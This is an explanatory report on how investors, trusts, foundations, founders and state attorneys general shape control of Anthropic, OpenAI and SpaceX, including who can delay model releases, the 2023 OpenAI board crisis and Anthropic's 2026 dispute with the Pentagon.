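Most of these rights protect investors' money. A board seat gives them broader influence, since a board can take up any question. But a director elected by investors still owes legal duties to the company as a whole, not to the fund that nominated them.

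Anthropic's investors had a board seat of this kind until the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Under an earlier charter, decisions listed in an unpublished agreement needed approval from either that director or 61% of the board. By September 2026, the charter gave the director only one special power, over share issues such as new employee option plans. If Anthropic went ahead with one without the director's approval, existing investors could gain protection against dilution.

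The preferred shares converted to common stock when the company listed. Shareholders now elect three directors in a general vote, which the founders control, so outside investors apparently can no longer fill a board seat on their own.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic separates the right to profits from the right to vote. Anthropic describes five classes of common stock in its filing:

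| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, financial investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only certain limited matters | No |
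| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The Class F share is new. Some weeks before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* relays Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally can't change the result of a vote. New share issues don't dilute the founders' 50.1%, which they would keep even if each gave away 98% of their stock.

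The founders' real share of the vote is higher, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the listing. Subtracting the known holdings of Amazon, Google, the other suppliers and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund leaves at most 8.6 billion in Class A. The founders' 1.68 billion shares are therefore at least 19.5% of that class:

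50.1% + 0.195 × 49.9% ≈ 60% of the general vote

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities through two irrevocable proxies, which Rijo found among the contracts attached to the filing.

The founders can lose this control in two ways. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the matter. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. In either case, strategic investors such as Amazon would still have no vote, though their stock generally gains votes once they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer.

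If Amazon's current shares carried votes, they would make up only about 9% of the general vote. So since the listing, the founders' share has done more than Class N's lack of votes to keep Amazon from controlling Anthropic.

Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic is unusual because its founders can't elect most of the board despite their majority.

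### The trust that elects the board's majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. Zinner explains that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

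Anthropic's trust had four trustees and one vacancy when the company filed. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support his view, since they know a lot about running institutions but none made a career in AI safety research.

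The trust has a working majority only if it fills its seats. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust were now a majority. A month later another director, Jay Kreps, resigned. According to loops, the trust hadn't replaced Kreps by early October, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and Amodei could break ties. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's influence before the listing, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elects a majority. The trust could restore its majority at any time by appointing a director, so the vacancy is weak evidence that anyone was preventing it from doing so.

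### Who can change or remove the trust

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, a provision it called a failsafe. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' safety commitments, made this its main objection. It argued that if shareholders could overrule, modify or abolish the trust, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked.

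The obvious danger was that a fund could buy enough shares to reach the supermajority needed to remove the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell its shares at a higher price. Amazon's and Google's large stakes made this seem more plausible, although their shares carry no votes.

The listing changed who could use the failsafe. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That explains why the Class E shares exist, which carry votes only on a few matters such as these protections. Rijo found that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. A rival therefore can't gain influence over the trust by hiring them.

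The size of the required majority matters less to outside investors than it seems. If the Class F share counts in this vote, everyone other than the founders holds about 40% of the vote combined, too little for even a simple majority. The founders would need only about 7 more percentage points to reach a two-thirds majority, and about 25 to reach 85% (both thresholds are illustrations). The Class F share may not count, but even then a hostile buyer would probably need the employees' votes.

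Shareholders could also try to remove the trust's power by changing Anthropic's charter. That was harder under the charter in force before the listing. According to loops, converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes.

The trust is now fairly safe from Amazon, Google or an activist fund, but it is exposed to Anthropic's founders and employees. Some check on the trustees is reasonable, because otherwise a handful of people who appoint each other would answer to nobody. But the trust exists partly to restrain Anthropic's management, and the seven founders include the chief executive and the president. Employees are a more independent check than the founders. They may care about Anthropic's mission more than a fund would, but many of them also own a lot of its stock.

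Critics had also complained about secrecy. As late as 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque. Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later, as part of its filing.

Outsiders can now read the trust agreement but can hardly enforce it. Sharma (2026), a specialist in AI standards, found in the commentary *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that to sue over the trust's terms, shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. The founders' Class F share and any stock the trustees own don't count towards the total. Ten percent of Class A is up to 860 million shares, which cost about $77 billion at the closing price on 20 November. Amazon and Google apparently can't qualify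 because their stock has no votes. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' holding company have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

### Who could delay a model at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model, ready to sell, is alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems. In the process Sharma describes, an internal group called the Frontier Red Team analyses how the model could help cyberattackers before each release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, then make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and release plan are adequate. They can delay the model or restrict access to it without asking any investor.

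Anthropic's board could overrule management's decision on a release in either direction, because Delaware law gives a company's directors final authority over its business. But the decision may not reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases.

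The trustees mostly can't order Anthropic to delay a launch. The company's filing expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise, and they can replace directors, who can in turn replace the chief executive. The threat of replacement is serious, but acting on it is slow, and a launch may be only days away.

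Anthropic's board and its trust each have a direct veto in one situation. If Anthropic's case for releasing a risky model relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create most of the danger, so that its own adds relatively little, both must explicitly approve the risk report. A lab is most likely to argue this way in a close race, so the veto covers some of the cases where commercial pressure is greatest. However, Anthropic wrote this policy and can change it.

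According to loops, the trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. It could then ask its directors to intervene.

Investors can respond only after a decision is made. An investor that disliked a delay, or thought a release was reckless, could sell its shares, sue, or (if it had votes) oppose three directors whom the founders can elect anyway.

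Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees. The trust is not publicly known to have forced Anthropic's management to delay or withdraw a model. The trustees may be weak, may persuade management in private or may have agreed with it so far, and outsiders can't tell which.

### OpenAI's foundation

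OpenAI also places a body with a public mission above its investors, but this body, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, is much richer. The Foundation controls OpenAI's business, which in October 2025 became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

The foundation received 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Later funding rounds have presumably reduced all three shares. Stokel-Walker still gave the foundation's stake as 26% in November 2026, but if the March round diluted everyone equally, it would be closer to 22%:

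26% × ($730 billion ÷ $852 billion) ≈ 22%

The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it alone the right to appoint and remove OpenAI's directors, regardless of these percentages. (OpenAI calls this stock Class N, a name Anthropic also uses for its non-voting shares.) So Microsoft could own more of OpenAI than the foundation does and still have no power to choose a director.

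### The conditions that two states attached

OpenAI's restructuring had to clear review by the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because the nonprofit's assets were charitable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions and would not oppose the plan in court.

The most important concession for model releases is in OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance its mission with shareholders' financial interests and other considerations. On paper, then, OpenAI's investors have a weaker claim than Anthropic's when the board delays a model for safety reasons. The strength of this restriction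 depends largely on which decisions count as safety issues, because a board that released a model early to match a competitor could describe the choice as a commercial one.

The agreement also strengthens the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

Delaware's conditions mostly protect the foundation's independence. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to have no seat on the company's board within a year. The foundation also keeps access to OpenAI's models, research tools and employees. Mondaq, a legal news service, adds that the company's mission must match the nonprofit's.

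OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the foundation's governance rights. Its senior staff meet them every quarter, and the foundation's board meets them twice a year. If OpenAI broke the conditions, the attorneys general could go to court. Anthropic has no comparable outside enforcer for its trust. But attorneys general are politicians with many other duties, and they would have to judge technical decisions they hear about mostly from OpenAI.

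### Who could delay a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release, and the foundation can replace the company's directors if they resist. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor has a publicly known right to order or cancel a delay.

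The committee has a more useful power than Anthropic's trust because it can act on a single model without first replacing anyone. Critics doubt that it will use this power. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, prefers the settlement to earlier proposals that would have left the foundation mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill finds it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation itself also has a financial conflict because nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock, so a delay that lowered the company's value would leave it less to spend on charity. Anthropic's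 trustees avoid this conflict because neither they nor the trust owns a share of the profits.

OpenAI has partly dealt with the overlap between the boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, about a month before Delaware's deadline, the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

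The conditions may change as OpenAI goes public. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. In that case, public investors would have influenced OpenAI's governance before buying any shares.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and revenue

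Microsoft's most valuable rights come from a commercial contract it negotiated alongside its investment in OpenAI. Under the original arrangement, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology and took a share of its revenue, 20% according to press reports. The licence didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. In theory, the board could therefore end Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI.

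The companies replaced that arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. According to their joint announcement:

- Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI, with safety guardrails.
- Microsoft may use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms AGI, whichever comes first.
- OpenAI goes on sharing revenue until the panel confirms AGI.
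- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended these terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

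These two changes gave OpenAI freedom to work with other companies and Microsoft certainty about what it would receive. The nonprofit's board lost the power to cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, by declaring AGI, though few noticed this at the time. Such a declaration would now barely affect what Microsoft receives.

The revenue share gives Microsoft a reason to want more sales, and therefore earlier releases, but no right to demand them. The licence differs because it can give a second company access to OpenAI's technology. In the October announcement, the companies said the research that Microsoft may access includes models meant only for internal use. Under that wording, OpenAI could withhold a dangerous model from the public while Microsoft still had some access to it. It is unclear what Microsoft could do with such a model, since the companies haven't published the full contract.

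The announcement also stated that OpenAI could now publish open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. This implies that the contract had restricted such releases, presumably because free copies would make an exclusive licence less valuable. This restriction is the clearest known example of an investor's contract limiting how a frontier lab releases a model. It may have lapsed now that the licence isn't exclusive.

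In return, OpenAI obtained a limit on Microsoft. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the panel has confirmed that AGI has been reached, the computing power for its models is capped. The companies said the cap was far above what the leading models of the time had needed, so it was unlikely to restrict Microsoft soon.

### What shareholders can sue over

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Shareholders can sue if they believe the directors have failed to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public purpose in the company's charter. A shareholder might argue that a long delay ignored investors' financial interests, or that a hasty release ignored public safety.

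An investor who sued directors for breaching the balancing duty would probably lose. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board that had read the safety test results and discussed the cost could defend almost any reasonable choice. Courts have barely tested the duty, so it is hard to know what they would find unreasonable. Members of the public can't sue under it, even if the company's conduct harms them.

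The law also sets a minimum holding. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company they need 2% or $20 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The gap is enormous for companies of this size:

| Company | Holding needed to sue over the balance |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, private, at $1.25 trillion | 2%, or $25 billion |
| Anthropic, listed, at $88.91 a share | $20 million, or about 225,000 shares |

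Amazon's first $15 billion would have bought about 1.8% of OpenAI at its March valuation, so Amazon might have needed another shareholder to join it in order to sue. At Anthropic, a medium-sized fund or a wealthy individual could sue alone. The minimum holding is based on outstanding shares, not votes, so holders of non-voting stock can also qualify. Going public made Anthropic's balancing duty enforceable by thousands of investors, and a listing would do the same for OpenAI's. Nearly all of Anthropic's investors still cannot enforce its trust agreement.

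These minimums apply only to suits over the balancing duty. Shareholders with smaller holdings can still bring the usual claims, for example that a company misled them about its risks. A lab that promises careful testing and then skips it may be more likely to face a claim like that than a suit over the balancing duty.

Since 2020, Delaware has allowed a company to drop its public benefit status with the approval of its board and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter sets a higher threshold. At Anthropic, this would require the agreement of the founders and of the board, a majority of which the trust elects. Outside shareholders could not force the change, and they could not block it on their own.

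### SpaceX, where one founder has the votes

SpaceX has neither a trust nor a foundation above its board. Before its listing, it adopted a share structure that gave Elon Musk stock with extra votes. The arithmetic of such stock favours the founder quickly. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one (an illustrative ratio), the founder needs only a little over 9% of the shares for a majority:

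10 × 9.1 ÷ (10 × 9.1 + 90.9) ≈ 50%

At Anthropic, the seven founders vote as a group and elect three of the seven directors, whereas Elon Musk's votes dominate board elections at SpaceX. If SpaceX's AI staff wanted to delay a model, Musk could support or overrule them, and outside shareholders could not replace him for either choice. This protects SpaceX from investors who want faster releases, but it also removes any shareholder check on Musk.

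The law also gives SpaceX's shareholders weaker rights. Musk's lab xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, well before it merged with SpaceX. SpaceX reincorporated from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they can sue on its behalf. At SpaceX's listing valuation of $1.77 trillion, 3% was worth about $53 billion.

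## How investors gain leverage without votes

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Microsoft has never had a vote on OpenAI's board. Investors like these still have leverage, meaning the ability to change a lab's decision, if they can withhold something the lab needs and can't replace in time. This can be money, compute, consent to a deal or support in the lab's dealings with the government.

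### Where leverage comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight if the organisation believes the person might leave.

An investor's leverage over a private lab depends more on the money it might still invest than on the money it has already invested. Selling its shares puts little pressure on the lab, because another investor pays for them and the lab keeps the original investment. Refusing to join the next funding round hurts the lab much more.

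Suppliers can gain leverage through hold-up, which Klein, Crawford and Alchian analysed in a 1978 paper. Hold-up can occur when a company has made an investment that is useful mainly with one partner. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab has written its training software for one supplier's chips, and switching would cost it $2 billion in engineering and $3 billion in lost sales. When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier can charge up to $5 billion more than a competitor would before the lab would be better off switching. A long contract prevents this until it expires, except on any terms it leaves open.

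An investor has less leverage over a lab that can get computing elsewhere, as OpenAI's early history shows. According to GeekWire, a technology news site that read more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI was using Amazon's cloud in 2016 and moved to Microsoft's after negotiating $50 million of donated computing. A year later, Microsoft decided that a much bigger project would cost too much, so OpenAI took it to Google. At that point Microsoft could turn down OpenAI's requests but had little influence over the lab. That changed in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

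### A rough measure

A simple ratio makes it easier to compare cases. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested whether it predicts what labs do:

leverage = (*W* − *R*) ÷ *F*

Here *W* is the value of what the investor can withhold, *R* is the value of the best replacement the lab could get in time, and *F* is the cash and investments the lab could spend at once. If the lab can replace everything the investor withholds, the ratio is zero. If the ratio is above one, the lab can't cover the gap from its own funds.

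For OpenAI in 2025, *W* is the $20 billion that its SoftBank-led funding round would have lost if the company had failed to restructure. The Information reported that OpenAI held about $17.5 billion in cash and securities in mid-2025. For Anthropic, *W* is the financing from Google and Amazon that it had not yet drawn.

| Case | Withheld | Replacement (assumed) | Free resources | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
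| OpenAI, 2025, no replacement | $20 billion | None | $17.5 billion | 1.14 |
| OpenAI, 2025, half replaced | $20 billion | $10 billion | $17.5 billion | 0.57 |
| Anthropic, end of September 2026 | $35 billion | None | $131.9 billion | 0.27 |
| Anthropic, end of November 2026 | $25 billion | None | About $249 billion | 0.10 |

OpenAI was also losing money quickly. Its audited accounts for 2025, made public by the journalist Ed Zitron and relayed by Cape Fear Advisors, show an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so the conditional money would cover about a year of losses. It is unclear how much of that money OpenAI could have replaced. Investors bought $6.6 billion of shares from its staff that October at a $500 billion valuation, so demand was strong, but some buyers probably expected the restructuring to go through.

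Anthropic's ratio is low even on the harsh assumption that nobody would replace the missing money. The November figure rises only to 0.14 when the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes for compute and leases over the next year is set aside.

Lost compute is hard to replace quickly, even with plenty of cash, because data centres take time to build. If *W*, *R* and *F* measure computing capacity, *F* is the lab's idle capacity. Anthropic has been paying high prices for short-term capacity, so it probably has little idle, and losing even a modest supplier would hurt. Amazon and Google have contracts with Anthropic that run into the 2030s, which limits what they could threaten. SpaceXAI can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and at full delivery its capacity will cost about $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic's annualised compute spending in the third quarter. SpaceXAI may therefore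 have the most leverage over Anthropic, though it isn't among Anthropic's known investors.

### When the investor needs the lab

A threat also gives an investor leverage only if the investor could carry it out without losing too much. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion. If Amazon held back $5 billion to force a decision and the dispute knocked 3% off Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose about $7 billion on paper. It would also be in a dispute with the largest user of its own AI chip, Trainium. Gains on Anthropic already matter to Amazon's results. Cape Fear Advisors found an increase of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from Amazon's Anthropic stock.

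Microsoft worried about this kind of dependence before OpenAI was widely known. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, worried in an internal email that OpenAI might outgrow Microsoft as Microsoft had outgrown IBM. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with most of the value. Four years later, Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported.

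By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft depended on each other. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs that year went to Microsoft, and Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue. If Microsoft had cut OpenAI off, it would have lost contracted revenue that no other customer could quickly replace.

Investors don't always depend so heavily on gains from their stakes in labs. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, found that gains on the OpenAI stake added only $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the September 2026 quarter. Microsoft depends on OpenAI much more for its orders than for those gains.

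### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed the president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. The directors sat on the board of a nonprofit and had a duty to its mission, and no investor had a vote. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the firing 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Five days later, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

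On paper the board had complete control. It lost because almost everything it needed to keep OpenAI running depended on other people.

**Job offers.** By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. GeekWire reported that Microsoft estimated it would cost about $25 billion to hire the whole team and match their pay and unvested shares. For a staff of about 770, that is about $32 million each. More than 700 of them soon signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned.

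**Shares awaiting sale.** The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion when the board fired Sam Altman. The firing put the sale in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023), which cited The Information. BNN Bloomberg added that the investors had not yet wired the money and that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also stood to lose a large payment if he did not return. The sale was set to continue as soon as the board reinstated him (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*).

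**Compute.** Microsoft was OpenAI's only large cloud provider. Semafor reported during the crisis that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the rest was to come as cloud computing. Microsoft isn't publicly known to have threatened to withhold the remaining money or computing, but it had little need to, because any plan to rebuild OpenAI with new staff would have relied on its cooperation.

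The venture investors were in a much weaker position than Microsoft. Beltran (2023) reported that on Monday night they were still fighting to bring Altman back and that some were considering suing the board. If the staff moved to Microsoft, the investors' shares might become worthless, whereas Microsoft would employ the researchers and still have its licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft could accept either outcome, which made its offer believable. According to BNN Bloomberg's sources, it was also open to Altman returning to OpenAI if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent another upheaval.

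### What the directors and Microsoft later said

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026, and people on both sides of the crisis testified under oath. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, said that Microsoft's job offer "changed the calculus for us". She said it made the employees' threat to leave far more credible and so strengthened Altman's position, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had written the report the board relied on but then voted to bring Altman back. He said he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian local news site.

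Nadella said he made the offer because many employees were about to leave, and Courthouse News reports that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. His account and Toner's support different sides of the case but match on how the offer worked.

Microsoft probably didn't start the revolt. GeekWire quotes an email in which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, described a "whole horde" of employees telling Altman and Brockman that they would resign, and the first researchers quit on Friday night, before any offer. The company then removed most of the risk of leaving within two days. Without Microsoft, employees could have joined a new company with other backers, but that would have taken weeks to arrange, and few people give up valuable shares for a company that doesn't exist yet.

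The court documents also show Microsoft's executives commenting on who should sit on the new board. In a text thread on 21 November, Altman asked whether certain candidates were acceptable. An unredacted version, published during the trial and described by GeekWire, shows that Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and later testified that both candidates had ties to Microsoft's competitors.

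Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, called the economist Larry Summers "too risky" because Altman's future would depend on Summers, who joined the board anyway. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, kept his seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined later. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his views. The board was legally free to ignore them, but the directors were trying to save a company that needed Microsoft's goodwill. The texts look like evidence of an informal veto over a few names, but they come from exhibits that Musk's lawyers chose to support his case.

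When asked why none of the directors he suggested had a safety background, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors who worked on AI policy and governance, left the board. So Microsoft's leverage affected the new board's expertise, even though Microsoft seems to have cared mainly about stability and competitors.

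### Money that depended on a new structure

Investors had already influenced OpenAI by leaving future funding uncertain. In 2022, the most-cited goal inside the company was $100 million of revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, later its technology chief. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach this figure to justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. GeekWire reports that OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team and its business with corporate customers.

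The later conditions concerned OpenAI's structure. Since 2019 its nonprofit had controlled a business that capped investors' profits. Investors were now paying far more and wanted ordinary shares without a cap. Press reports said investors in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. That gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, but the sum was small enough that it could probably have raised it elsewhere.

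In March 2025, SoftBank set a shorter deadline for OpenAI's restructuring and tied much more money to it. The round began with $10 billion that spring, and SoftBank could cut the second payment from $30 billion to $10 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

The restructuring also needed Microsoft's consent. OpenAI's 2019 agreement required approval of major decisions by investors who had contributed a majority of the invested money, and GeekWire found that Microsoft had supplied 85% of it at the time. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on the board but that its approval rights covered the restructuring. This formal veto became more valuable once SoftBank had set a deadline, because OpenAI would still need Microsoft's consent even if it found another investor.

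The two companies argued over what Microsoft's old rights were worth. Microsoft's advisers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's advisers put it at $353 billion. It may seem odd for an investor to argue for the lower number, but Microsoft's claim was largely a capped sum, which it had projected at $92 billion in 2023. A fixed sum is a larger share of a less valuable company:

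- $92 billion ÷ $177 billion ≈ 52%
- $92 billion ÷ $353 billion ≈ 26%

This is a simplification, because the cap was due to grow by 20% a year from 2025 and Microsoft might never have received the full amount. The companies settled on 32.5% in September 2025, closer to the figure that favours OpenAI. The SoftBank round then diluted the stake to about 27%. At the new $500 billion valuation, that stake was worth $135 billion, and it was no longer capped.

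Microsoft could have held out for more, but it also wanted the deal, which removed the cap and secured its access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. If the SoftBank round had collapsed, it would have hurt OpenAI, Microsoft's largest cloud customer.

### What OpenAI kept

The plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank still invested, which suggests that its condition required a conventional company with ordinary shares but not the end of nonprofit control. The attorneys general had a stronger position than any investor because OpenAI couldn't replace them as it could an investor.

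The nonprofit kept the power to choose the directors, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. But the nonprofit gave up a claim on future profits. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, explained that under the 2023 terms it would have received only $6.08 billion of the first $275 billion paid out, about 2%, but was also entitled to the profits left after all the investors had reached their targets. It exchanged that claim for 26% of the shares. The shares are the better deal if OpenAI does moderately well, but the worse one if its profits eventually far exceed the old caps.

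Investors therefore changed who gets the profits, and probably when the restructuring happened, but they gained much less say in who runs the company.

### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two of these uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said in late February that the company could not comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The department then moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could force military contractors to stop using its models, and President Trump told federal agencies to phase them out.

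Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) gives the best account of what investors did, drawn from seven sources. Amodei discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were in contact with Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Investors told Anthropic they supported it but wanted a solution, above all one that avoided the label. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials. Reuters doesn't report that anyone demanded he drop the two limits, or threatened to withhold money if he didn't.

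Investors also disagreed with each other. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six of them, mostly from small firms. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the company had done the right thing even if it lost money as a result. Anthropic had about 270 investors, so it was unlikely to hear one clear demand from them.

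In public, the largest investors did little to help. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, two people briefed on the meeting told Albergotti (2026, *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia objected to the label in writing but did not name Anthropic. The investors' silence is hard to interpret, because one investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the situation and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

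Anthropic didn't yield on either limit and went to court. In August, a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October, Anthropic was asking the full appeals court to rehear that case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

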